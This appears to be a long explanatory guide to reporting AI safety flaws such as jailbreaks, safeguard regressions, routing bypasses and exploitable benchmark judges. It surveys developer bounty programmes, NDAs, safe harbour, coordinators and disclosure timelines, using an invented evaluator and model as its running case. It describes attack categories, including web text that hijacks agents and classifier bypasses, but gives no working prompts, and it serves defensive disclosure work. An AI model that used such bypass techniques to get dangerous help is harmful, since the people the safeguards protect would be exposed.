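People who receive reports often complain that the impact is overstated. Daniel Stenberg, creator of the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complained that many reporters try to twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability. Asking a language model for a severity score can make this worse. A speaker at the CVE Program's forum reported that models tend to inflate the score when asked for a single number and may do better when they rate each attribute against a written definition. A triager who has already read many "critical" reports will pay more attention to a measured count, such as "45 of 500, up from 10", than to another severity label.

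A notice that omits the model version can waste weeks. If it refers only to "the current Heron" and the developer updates the model the next morning, its staff will test the new version, may find nothing wrong and could close the report.

A reporter may claim an advertised reward through the programme that offers it, but she shouldn't ask for money to reveal the method or stay silent. Such a demand could amount to extortion, and it gives the recipient a reason to pass the message to its lawyers before its engineers. Even legitimate rewards can distort reports. According to curl's notice about the end of its bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, payment gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems. OpenAI generally doesn't participate in bounty programmes when it reports flaws to others.

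A publication date can sound like a threat if it is worded as a punishment. Duarte writes that she will publish two rates on 20 November, whether or not the developer cooperates. By contrast, "Fix this by Friday or I'll post the prompts" threatens to expose the public to harm if the company is slow. It also damages the evaluator's claim to good faith, on which her legal protection may depend. Either side might publish the correspondence later, so she should write nothing she would be embarrassed to see in a newspaper.

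Unchecked machine-written reports are now a large part of the problem. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum described some reports with fabricated evidence and others that referred to files and functions that didn't exist. Several participants said that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that false ones now often looked professional, so recipients can no longer treat good writing as a sign of care. Curl's maintainers tried requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

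An evaluator may use a model to find or describe a flaw if a person checks the result. OpenAI requires a security engineer to review each report of a flaw found by an automated system, and a second engineer to review flaws found by the first. Anthropic also has people review its models' findings before it reports them. An evaluator who works alone can ask a colleague to compare the notice with the raw records. The colleague opens every request identifier, recalculates the rates, checks the version string character by character and deletes any claim the records don't support. The evaluator should not put dangerous transcripts into any hosted model she uses for help with the wording.

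Length is the last thing to check, because language models tend to write far more than a triager needs. Stig Palmquist, a panellist at the forum, recommended including only the detail needed to understand and reproduce the problem. For an AI finding, that usually means sending a one-page notice first and the prompts later.

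## Where can a finding be reported, and on what terms?

Ines Duarte knew where to send her notice because Heron's imaginary developer has a security address, but many real companies don't publish one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 of them.

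### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering nine AI categories. They searched company websites, bounty platforms such as HackerOne, and security.txt files, where website owners list a security contact. They found documents from 168 companies, 48 of which mentioned flaws specific to AI, and recorded which kinds of flaw those 48 accepted or excluded.

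The percentages in the study have different denominators and are easy to misread:

| Result | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 96 | All companies | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI flaws | 48 | All companies | 18% |
| Policy includes a safe harbour | About 32 | Policies that mention AI flaws | 67% |
| Prompt injection accepted | 10 | 14 policies that mention it | 71% |
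| Harmful output accepted | 10 | 22 mentions | 45% |
| Jailbreaks accepted | 3 | 11 policies that mention them | 27% |

Only three of the 264 AI companies, about 1%, listed jailbreaks as eligible, so the quarter in the last row is not the share that wants to hear about them. Eight companies excluded jailbreaks, and the rest either had no policy or didn't mention them.

These figures probably understate how many companies will read a report. Some companies don't pay rewards for AI flaws but accept reports of them through a separate channel. Another ten run private programmes whose scope only invited researchers can see. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

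The study covers policies up to August 2025, and companies have been changing them quickly. The earliest AI-related change that Piao and colleagues traced was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. At least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024. Several of the most relevant programmes opened after the study ended.

### Reporting routes at five developers

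Anthropic has the most reporting routes, and their terms differ sharply. Its main bug bounty covers infrastructure and code. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from that bounty but asks people to report them by email with enough detail to reproduce them. Its older disclosure policy lists a different email address for the same purpose. An evaluator can write to both addresses if her first message leaves out the method.

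Anthropic has a separate programme for biological threats, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Researchers must apply, and those accepted receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with the current classifiers. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that bars them from revealing any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks on the same subject through a form linked from Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

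In July 2026, Anthropic announced a further programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit without an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers.

OpenAI also divides its programmes into public and private ones. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks such as web page text that hijacks a user's AI agent. The hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. The programme runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that either the safety or the security team may handle a submission.

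In July, OpenAI (2026) replaced its occasional biology campaigns with a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants sign an NDA. In the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. To win that round, a participant needed a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

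The latest change concerns ordinary software bugs. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) describes the larger security rewards OpenAI announced in November and mentions no change for jailbreaks.

When AI Frontiers compared the developers in August, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offered less. All three excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relied on feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products, and SpaceXAI gave an email address for safety issues.

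| Route | What it takes | Who can report | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, biology form | Universal biology jailbreaks | Anyone | None stated | No terms stated |
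| Anthropic, email | Other jailbreaks and safety issues | Anyone | None stated | No separate terms for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Restricted by an NDA |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking and other abuse risks | Anyone | Varies | Under the programme's rules |
| Google, in-product feedback | Individual bad answers | Any user | None | No terms stated |
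| SpaceXAI, email | Model issues | Anyone | None stated | No terms stated |

None of these routes was designed for a safeguard regression. Duarte's finding would not qualify for a biology bounty, because she used plain requests and found only three dangerous answers, all on one subject. If Heron's developer had a programme like OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, she could argue that the regression fits the exception for flaws with a specific fix, since the developer could restore the old version. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's programme also covers design and implementation flaws that let people bypass protections against abuse, if material harm could result. So a classifier that an update accidentally switched off might qualify, but a clever prompt would not.

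### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Google's reasons, in the bounty rules that Piao and colleagues quote, are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. It has also argued that fixing content problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, which doesn't suit a programme that rewards individual bugs.

The first reason comes from ordinary security, where a flaw that lets people damage only their own accounts isn't worth paying for. It applies less well to dangerous knowledge, because if a model explains how to make a weapon, the victims are people who never used the model. The second reason is stronger, but a developer can block one technique without being able to block them all. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave add in their AI Frontiers article that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based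 on a few examples.

Other companies had more practical objections. Eight told researchers that at least one category of AI flaw had too little demonstrable impact, and seven considered the behaviour expected. Five, including Meta, cited problems with reproducibility. Meta excludes issues that nobody can reproduce consistently. An evaluator can partly answer that objection by reporting how often the flaw occurs, as Duarte did, but a company that wants the same result every time may still reject the report.

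Cost is another plausible reason. FAR.AI's search of public techniques found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At Anthropic's top rate of $35,000 each, Google would pay about $8.7 million for them. Google could refuse to pay for close variants, but its staff would still have to decide which jailbreaks were new. Bounties are therefore most practical for developers whose safeguards are already hard to break.

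These reasons count much more strongly against paying for every jailbreak than against accepting unpaid reports. An inbox for unpaid reports also needs staff, but a developer could limit it to subjects where a single answer can do severe harm, as Anthropic does with its biology form.

### The case against broad NDAs and private grading

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

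Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper report that developers dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act. The two also tried Google's feedback tools, which let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe a technique. Google didn't acknowledge the feedback or let them track it.

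This is one side's account of a few cases. xAI's staff could have fixed the jailbreak without writing back, so the automated reply doesn't show that they ignored it. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether a fix is under way, so she has no basis for deciding how long to keep the finding private.

A major complaint about the paid programmes is that their NDAs have no end date. An ordinary software security embargo ends after a few months, and in the meantime a researcher can tell others whose products are affected. The biology NDAs leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. The public may never learn how many jailbreaks researchers reported to a company or how quickly it fixed them.

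Some secrecy is reasonable. If Anthropic's test questions leaked, people seeking to misuse AI would learn what the company considers most dangerous, and developers could no longer use the questions as a fair test. A jailbreak may also still work on other developers' models after one developer has fixed it. But these risks don't justify stopping a researcher from reporting that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in May.

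The contrast between Anthropic's programmes is harder to explain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the cyber programme open because the government's shutdown of Fable 5 put the company under pressure. The subject may also matter, because a software maker can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. This could justify tighter control of biology prompts and answers, though a researcher could still safely publish the date and the result.

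Anthropic awards its biology bounties at its sole discretion under an internal rubric, and OpenAI decides at its discretion whether to pay for partial successes. A company that has to pay for a finding and would be embarrassed by it has two reasons to rate it low. Anyone who offers a reward has to decide who earned it, but a researcher who can't see the rubric can't argue that the company misapplied it.

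Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs for full prompts and harmful outputs. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Each developer would publish its rubric in enough detail for an expert to apply it, and an independent expert would hear appeals. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and published statistics would include it. They also want programmes to run all year and cover more kinds of harm.

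Anthropic's biology form was already open to everyone, so they slightly overstate the gaps when they argue that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Much of their criticism remains valid, because the form doesn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic makes no legal promise on the form's page to the people who use it.

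The article also suggests that developers may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence later. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill. The testimony shows a general concern about lawsuits but doesn't establish why any particular report went unanswered.

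An evaluator who already has a finding should read the NDA before she applies to a bounty program, because it may cover work she did before signing. She can ask for a written exception that lets her publish the rate and notify other developers. If the company refuses, she has to choose between the reward and her freedom to publish. If she gives up the reward, she can still report the finding through an open form or email address.

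### Legal exposure and safe harbour

An evaluator who sends a model hundreds of harmful requests will usually break the developer's terms of use, even if she intends to report the results. The developer could close her account or sue for breach of contract. She might also face a claim under a computer misuse law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depending on what she did and where she lives.

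A safe harbour reduces these risks, but she has to check what it covers. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with their answers. In the next paragraph, Anthropic invites jailbreak reports by email, but it's unclear whether the promise protects the person who did the testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see this as a general problem, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the reporting channels that carry legal protection.

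Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise not to take legal action doesn't mention account suspensions. An evaluator who reaches a model through a router may be subject to the terms of the router, the host and the developer, and a promise from one of them doesn't stop the others from suing.

Anthropic expects researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists, which is another reason to limit the number of runs. Researchers must not demand payment as a condition of disclosure. They also have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling a third party or the public about a vulnerability. Read literally, this could apply to telling an independent replicator or a coordinator, although Anthropic lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. An evaluator who wants someone to replicate her finding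 should ask for permission in her initial notice.

Other policies may give her less to rely on. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in only 18% of policies that don't mention AI. Many required researchers to obey "all applicable laws", or similar, without naming any. Some companies also exclude people who are from particular countries or under sanctions.

Before a large test, the evaluator can describe her plan to the company and ask in writing whether its safe harbour applies. If the answer is vague or the subject is dangerous, she should consult a lawyer. She should use only her own accounts. She should also keep a dated copy of the policy, because under Anthropic's bounty terms, the version in force when she reports a flaw still applies after an update.

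### What a coordinator can do

CERT/CC remains the most established option when a flaw affects several companies. A reporter fills in its web form, and staff decide whether to take the case. If they do, they invite the affected companies to VINCE, their online coordination platform, where the companies and the reporter can exchange messages. Each company records whether its products are affected and can add a statement. CERT/CC drafts a public note, shares it with the participants for comment, and then publishes it.

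Reporting through CERT/CC saves an evaluator from holding a dozen separate conversations, and a company may take a message from CERT/CC more seriously than one from a stranger. The process can handle jailbreaks, as it did in April 2025, when CERT/CC published a note on two that worked on chatbots from several developers. But CERT/CC can't force a company to reply or fix the flaw. To reduce the risk of a leak, an evaluator can ask CERT/CC's staff to describe the flaw in general terms until each company has named a contact.

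Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind one of the draft severity scales, have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If an evaluator tells one member about a jailbreak, that company may be able to warn the others. But members decide what to share, so she can't count on this, and companies outside the Forum may hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

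Other services are less developed. FLARE-AI can pass reports into CERT/CC's process, but AI Frontiers notes that it depends on developers choosing to take part. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse. Before relying on the clearinghouse, an evaluator should check whether it accepts reports from the public and covers model behaviour as well as software.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do more than any of these. It would check reporters' identities, grade each jailbreak against a common rubric and notify the affected developers and governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help reporters publish and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how often each model was jailbroken and how long repairs took.

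Having an outsider grade findings would remove the conflict of interest in the current bounties, although a clearinghouse that depends on developers' money might hesitate to embarrass them. Notifying governments at the same time as developers might deter developers from joining, because officials shut down Fable 5 within a day of receiving a report whose severity experts still dispute. But a government that heard only after the repair could do nothing to protect the public in the meantime. The clearinghouse would need a rule for which findings go to governments immediately.

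### What to do when there is no channel

The first place to look is the security.txt file on the company's website. Anthropic's file links to a submission form and the disclosure policy, and has an expiry date at the end of 2026. Once that date has passed, the contact may be out of date. The company's security page, terms of service and bounty platform profile come next. If these give only a sales or support address, the evaluator can use it to ask who receives confidential security reports, naming the product but leaving out the flaw.

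Some routing bypasses may not be covered by any company's disclosure policy. Anthropic, for instance, limits its policy to systems it owns or controls and refers researchers to third parties for other systems. A missing classifier on another company's servers is therefore outside the policy, even though Anthropic's model is giving the answers. The evaluator should notify the host first and also tell the developer. If the host has no contact or doesn't reply, the router may be the most useful recipient.

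A benchmark may have no security contact, but the paper usually names a corresponding author, and the code repository shows who has worked on it recently. University email addresses often stop working when students graduate, so the evaluator may have to try a co-author or the supervisor. Some code-hosting sites, including GitHub, let maintainers accept private vulnerability reports if they turn the feature on. A public issue is fine for reporting a wrong answer in a public answer key. If the judge is exploitable, the evaluator can open a public issue asking for a private contact, without mentioning the flaw.

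If the academics have abandoned the benchmark, someone else may still run its leaderboard or maintain its scoring software. Whoever does can pause new entries or add a warning, even if they can't repair the judge. Developers who use the benchmark in release decisions may also have staff who can write a patch.

When none of this produces a contact, the evaluator can take the finding to a coordinator. CERT/CC is most likely to help if the flaw resembles a software vulnerability, such as a judge that lets a submission take over the grading computer. It has less reason to take a case about inflated scores. For those cases, a researcher who maintains a similar benchmark may be a better intermediary. The evaluator should record each address she tried and the date, so that the coordinator doesn't repeat her search and she can later show that she tried to make contact.

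## How long should publication wait?

Duarte's notice gave Heron's developer 45 days, the period that CERT adopted in 2000. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff still publish a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Other organisations wait anywhere from two weeks to indefinitely, and two of the best known shortened their deadlines in November 2026.

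### Five existing policies

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a bug, then wait another 30 days for users to install the patch. The team has dropped the extra 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Project Zero will cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

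Anthropic announced its own change three days after Project Zero did. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in other people's software. The deadline is 90 days for flaws reported before January 2027. From then on, it is 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others.

Mozilla's 0DIN gives vendors up to 120 days to fix a flaw in an application. It sets no deadline for model flaws, and publishes each one when it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. OpenAI does not commit to a timetable for the flaws it finds in other companies' software.

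| Policy | What starts the clock | Time to publication | What shortens it | What extends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | The initial report | 45 days | Active exploitation or an especially serious threat | Repairs that require changes to a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero | The report to the vendor | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Active exploitation, details already public, or a request from the vendor | Rare exceptions, mainly for hardware |
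| Anthropic, from January 2027 | The report to the vendor | 30 or 45 days | A patch, or active exploitation (7 days) | 14 days on request if a fix is under way |
| 0DIN, applications | Contact with the vendor | Up to 120 days | No contact after three attempts in two weeks (within 30 days) | None stated |
| 0DIN, models | None | When 0DIN considers the flaw mitigated | None stated | 0DIN's judgement |
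| OpenAI | None | No fixed period | Permission, active exploitation, an unresponsive vendor or a legal duty | OpenAI's judgement |

The start date of the waiting period matters as much as its length. CERT/CC tells vendors that it counts from its first attempt to contact them, so they can't gain time by ignoring its messages. If the period started only when a developer accepted the report, the developer could dispute the finding for two months and still have the whole period left.

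Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero gives them the same time for every flaw. Project Zero reasons that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. An evaluator of AI systems can accept that argument and still use severity to decide how urgently to ask for a repair and how much detail to withhold.

Even strict deadlines have exceptions. As of July 2025, Google Project Zero's policy page (2019, since updated) listed extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that have already passed its 90-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

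All these deadlines except 0DIN's rule for models were designed for software. They also apply to an organisation when it reports a flaw, and the same organisation may set itself no deadline for fixing flaws that others report to it. Anthropic, for example, promises outside researchers in its bug bounty an acknowledgement within three business days and a prompt investigation, but no date for a repair.

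### How long repairs take

There is little published evidence on how quickly companies fix AI flaws, so the times below are rough planning estimates. If the recipient gives its own estimate and a reason for it, the evaluator should use that estimate instead.

| Finding | Quickest way to reduce the danger | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard regression | Restore the old version: hours to a few days | Retrain the new version: several weeks |
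| Technique that gets past a classifier | Block more borderline requests: hours to a few days | Retrain the classifier: two to six weeks |
| Routing bypass | Stop using the route: a day to a week | Install and test a classifier on the host: several weeks |
| Judge vulnerability | Post a warning and pause new scores: a day or two | Patch the judge and rescore: several weeks, or months for a redesign |
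| Flaw in released weights | Ask hosts to add a classifier: days to weeks | None for copies people already have |

Restoring an old version is quick only if the developer still has it ready to run. It also removes whatever the new version improved, and apps may already depend on those improvements. A router can drop a host faster. For example, OpenRouter removed the false Maverick endpoint within six days of Parikh's message. If no other host offers the model, the apps that used it stop working.

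A maintainer may be able to patch a benchmark's scoring program in an afternoon, but rerunning the benchmark takes longer and costs money. For released weights, publication only needs to wait until hosts have had time to add protections.

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Fable 5 is a rare case with published dates and results. Anthropic trained it during the 18 days in June 2026 when export controls kept the model offline, and reports that in over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found. Other developers with less reason to hurry may need longer.

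Someone who keeps trying may still get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If 1% of independent attempts got through, 50 attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that in the few cases that aren't blocked, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If so, the 1% failure rate overstates the remaining danger. But the 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

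Anthropic has not published how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. If users sent a million such requests a day, wrongly blocking even an extra 0.5% would affect 5,000 requests a day, perhaps to stop a technique that only a few people use. Users would still get an answer, because Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without the false-refusal rate, outsiders can't tell how good the repair was, because a classifier that blocked every question about code would also stop the technique.

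Anthropic can widen or narrow its "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A developer with such a control could widen the margin on the day it confirms a bypass and narrow it after retraining. Narrowing it can be slow, since Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining Fable's biology classifier to allow more harmless questions. An evaluator should therefore ask for two dates, one for the temporary block and one for the finished repair.

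### Short deadlines or indefinite silence?

Project Zero argues for deadlines mainly from experience. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months or never came. After the team introduced deadlines, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 bugs within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period, or 97% in total, between February 2015 and July 2025. Security practice also improved in other ways over those years, so the deadlines don't explain all of the improvement.

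A newer argument for a shorter wait is that two people using language models are more likely to find the same bug. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023. Some of that increase probably comes from a rise in submissions overall, but a duplicate usually means someone else knew about the flaw.

The objection to shorter deadlines is that the people who repair software can't keep up. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will burn out and give up. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could make them fix the bugs it reports before more severe ones, or lead some vendors to stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

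Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every bug her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. Anthropic's dashboard lists known patches for only 12% of the flaws the company had reported by early November. Those projects may have had less time, and some patches may be missing from the count, but the number of reports probably also helps explain the low share. Shivam reports in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* that serious bugs take about two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest repairs. A short deadline is easier to defend for one carefully checked report than for hundreds at once.

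Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unfixed bugs gives attackers little help. Each bug is usually just one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another bug. This argument often fails for jailbreaks, because a person with no technical skill can copy a working prompt. So an evaluator who adopts a disclosure deadline from software security should not assume that publishing the same amount of technical detail is safe.

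That difference is the best argument for withholding publication indefinitely. A prompt that gets dangerous help from released weights will work just as well after 90 days, and a technique that one developer has blocked may still work on other models. 0DIN avoids this problem by waiting until mainstream models are safe, but it alone decides when that is. One slow developer could therefore keep a flaw secret for years while customers keep trusting the safeguard.

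CERT/CC argues against silence because other people often publish flaws before a fix exists, sometimes with working exploits. The same happens with jailbreaks. AI Frontiers reports that many people who find them post them on X instead of signing a non-disclosure agreement.

A general account of a finding meets most of the need for publication without exposing a dangerous method. Researchers can therefore set a fixed date for publishing the result and keep the method private until it is safe to release.

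### A proposed schedule

This schedule is a proposal for findings that justify a hold, and no existing policy sets it out. The example dates come from Duarte's invented case. Days are calendar days unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Day | Step | Basis for the number | Duarte's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the initial notice | CERT/CC counts from its first contact attempt | 6 October |
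| 3 | The recipient acknowledges it | Anthropic's bounty and 0DIN both promise a first reply within three business days | 9 October |
| 10 | The recipient estimates the repair time | A date before the severity checkpoint | 16 October |
| 14 | Both sides review the severity; if there is no reply, the evaluator contacts a coordinator | 0DIN aims to validate reports in two weeks; Anthropic turns to a coordinator after 15 days | 20 October |
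| 30 | The evaluator retests the repair | Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws | 5 November |
| 38 | She sends a last notice with the text she will publish | One week to correct mistakes | 13 November |
| 45 | She publishes the result | CERT/CC's deadline, and Anthropic's for less serious flaws | 20 November |
| 59 | She publishes if she has granted an extension | Anthropic's 14-day extension | 4 December |

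The evaluator can publish the method no sooner than 30 days after a successful retest, and only if it no longer gets dangerous help from other widely used models. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Google will wait at least as long before automatically publishing reports that earned $10,000 or more. Both delays were designed for software, but users of a hosted model don't have to install a patch, so the 30 days mainly give the evaluator time to check other models and make sure the repair lasts.

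For an open-source benchmark, delaying publication after the patch achieves much less, because the public patch shows readers what was wrong. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately. The maintainer should prepare the warning and the rescoring plan before making the patch public.

A 30-day deadline for the result would be too short if a developer had to retrain a classifier and the evaluator then had to test it. Ninety days would leave people relying on a failed safeguard for another month and a half, even though the result alone usually gives attackers little help. If the repair passes its retest early, the two sides can agree to publish sooner.

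The evaluator should grant at most one extension, and only if the developer gives a date for the repair. Project Zero's figures suggest that a short extension is worth having. Of the 298 bugs that missed the 90-day deadline, vendors fixed 238, or 80%, within the next 14 days.

By the severity checkpoint, both sides should have new evidence. The developer can report whether it has found misuse in its logs, and the evaluator can report whether other public models now give the same help. If the finding looks worse than it first did, the evaluator asks for a temporary block immediately instead of waiting for the full repair. If it turns out to be harmless, she need not wait until day 45 to publish.

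Duarte might also announce earlier that a report exists. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero named the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details (Willis, 2025). It did this to alert companies that build on the vendor's product and would have to pass on the fix. Companies that build apps on a model could also benefit from early notice. But Duarte used plain requests, so naming Heron 4.2 would tell people who want to misuse the model which version to try. An early announcement is safer when the technique is hard to find.

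### Testing the repair

A developer can make a report look resolved by blocking the exact prompts in it. The evaluator can detect this if she writes more prompts than she sends. Suppose she writes 40 prompts that use the same technique, sends a random 20 and keeps the rest. Before the repair, 12 of the 20 prompts in each group work. Afterwards, none of the prompts she sent work, but 9 of those she kept still do. The developer has blocked the reported prompts, but the technique still works almost as often on the others.

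If the safeguard blocked all 20 of the prompts the evaluator kept, the exact 95% interval would still include failure rates of up to 17%. To claim a block rate above 99%, a tester would need 368 refusals in a row. The developer can run most of those tests internally, using prompts that the evaluator supplies after the repair is complete so that the developer's staff can't train the classifier on them.

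The retest should also include harmless requests on the same subject, because a repair can work by refusing everything. If a classifier blocked 2% of harmless chemistry questions before the repair and 15% afterwards, the final publication should include both figures. The developer may later loosen the classifier to reduce complaints, which could reopen the bypass, so the evaluator should repeat a small part of the test before publishing the method.

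The researcher should retest every route she originally reported. A developer may add a classifier to its own app but leave the API unprotected, and a host may be running an older copy of the model. If the repair was to routing, she should also test it with fallbacks turned on.

If the repair blocks only the reported prompts, the evaluator tells the developer which part of the technique still works and offers the 14-day extension. The waiting period doesn't restart, because a developer could then delay publication indefinitely with a series of weak patches. At the end of the extension, the evaluator publishes the result, including the failed repair, but still withholds the method.

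### When the schedule breaks down

An automatic reply doesn't count as an acknowledgement. If nobody has answered by day 14, the evaluator contacts a coordinator and tries any other address she can find. RCE Security, a small security firm, estimates in its *Disclosure Policy* that 95% of vendors who stay silent for 14 days never reply, based on its own cases. The firm publishes at that point. An evaluator with a dangerous jailbreak should not copy this, because the method would become public while the model was still exposed. She can publish the result on day 45, after repeating the test in case the developer has fixed the flaw without telling her.

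A disagreement about severity shouldn't move the date either. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating of a software flaw, and CERT/CC includes the vendor's statement in its public note even when it disagrees with the vendor. The evaluator can publish both views, ideally with an opinion from an independent expert who has seen the evidence. If the developer refuses to fix the behaviour because it considers it normal, the embargo no longer has a purpose. Under its earlier policy, Project Zero published the technical details of such bugs and marked them "WontFix". For a dangerous jailbreak, the evaluator should report that the developer refused to fix it but withhold the prompts.

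If there is a leak, she first checks what has become public. A rumour that Heron has a weakness doesn't reveal how to exploit it, and confirming the rumour in detail could do more harm than the leak. If the working method is already circulating, she tells every recipient the same day and publishes a warning as soon as the developer has had a few hours to respond. The warning shouldn't link to the leaked method.

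Evidence of active misuse shortens the schedule to seven days at most. Anthropic uses that period for exploited software flaws and may add another seven days if the maintainer is working on a fix. The warning should go out sooner if people can protect themselves, for example by switching to another host. A seven-day limit can be unrealistic, and Project Zero extended it for four exploited flaws in 2020, three of them to about 100 days. Since an AI developer can often restore an old version or turn off a feature within a week, an evaluator should rarely need to grant an extension that long.

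When several companies receive the notice, they should all have the same deadline, and the slowest shouldn't set it. Project Zero usually avoids sharing its reports with third parties because it has seen this cause leaks and slower patches. If the evaluator discovers another affected host on day 35, she might give it 14 days. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) reports that this is the longest embargo open-source security mailing lists accept. She can postpone the shared deadline by a few days to allow this, but not by another 45.

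If four of five hosts have fixed a routing bypass by the deadline, the researcher can publish that one host remains unprotected without naming it. The router can privately warn its customers and stop sending their requests to that host.

### What to publish at the end

The final account should let readers judge the finding and the response without repeating the attack. Duarte might publish the following on 20 November:

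> On 5 October 2026, Heron 4.2 answered 45 of 500 requests for help with serious crimes, compared with 10 for Heron 4.1. The increase was 7 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 4 to 10. I used the developer's API with default settings. I told the developer on 6 October. It replied on 8 October, restored version 4.1 on 12 October and released version 4.2.1 on 2 November. On 5 November, version 4.2.1 answered 8 of the original requests and 3 of 200 new ones. It refused 12 of 300 harmless questions, compared with 9 for version 4.1. Three of the original answers, all on one subject, could have helped someone cause severe harm. I am withholding the subject and the prompts because other models may give similar answers. An independent evaluator has repeated the test, and I have published a hash of the full record. The developer agrees with the rates but considers the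 three answers less serious than I do. Its statement follows.

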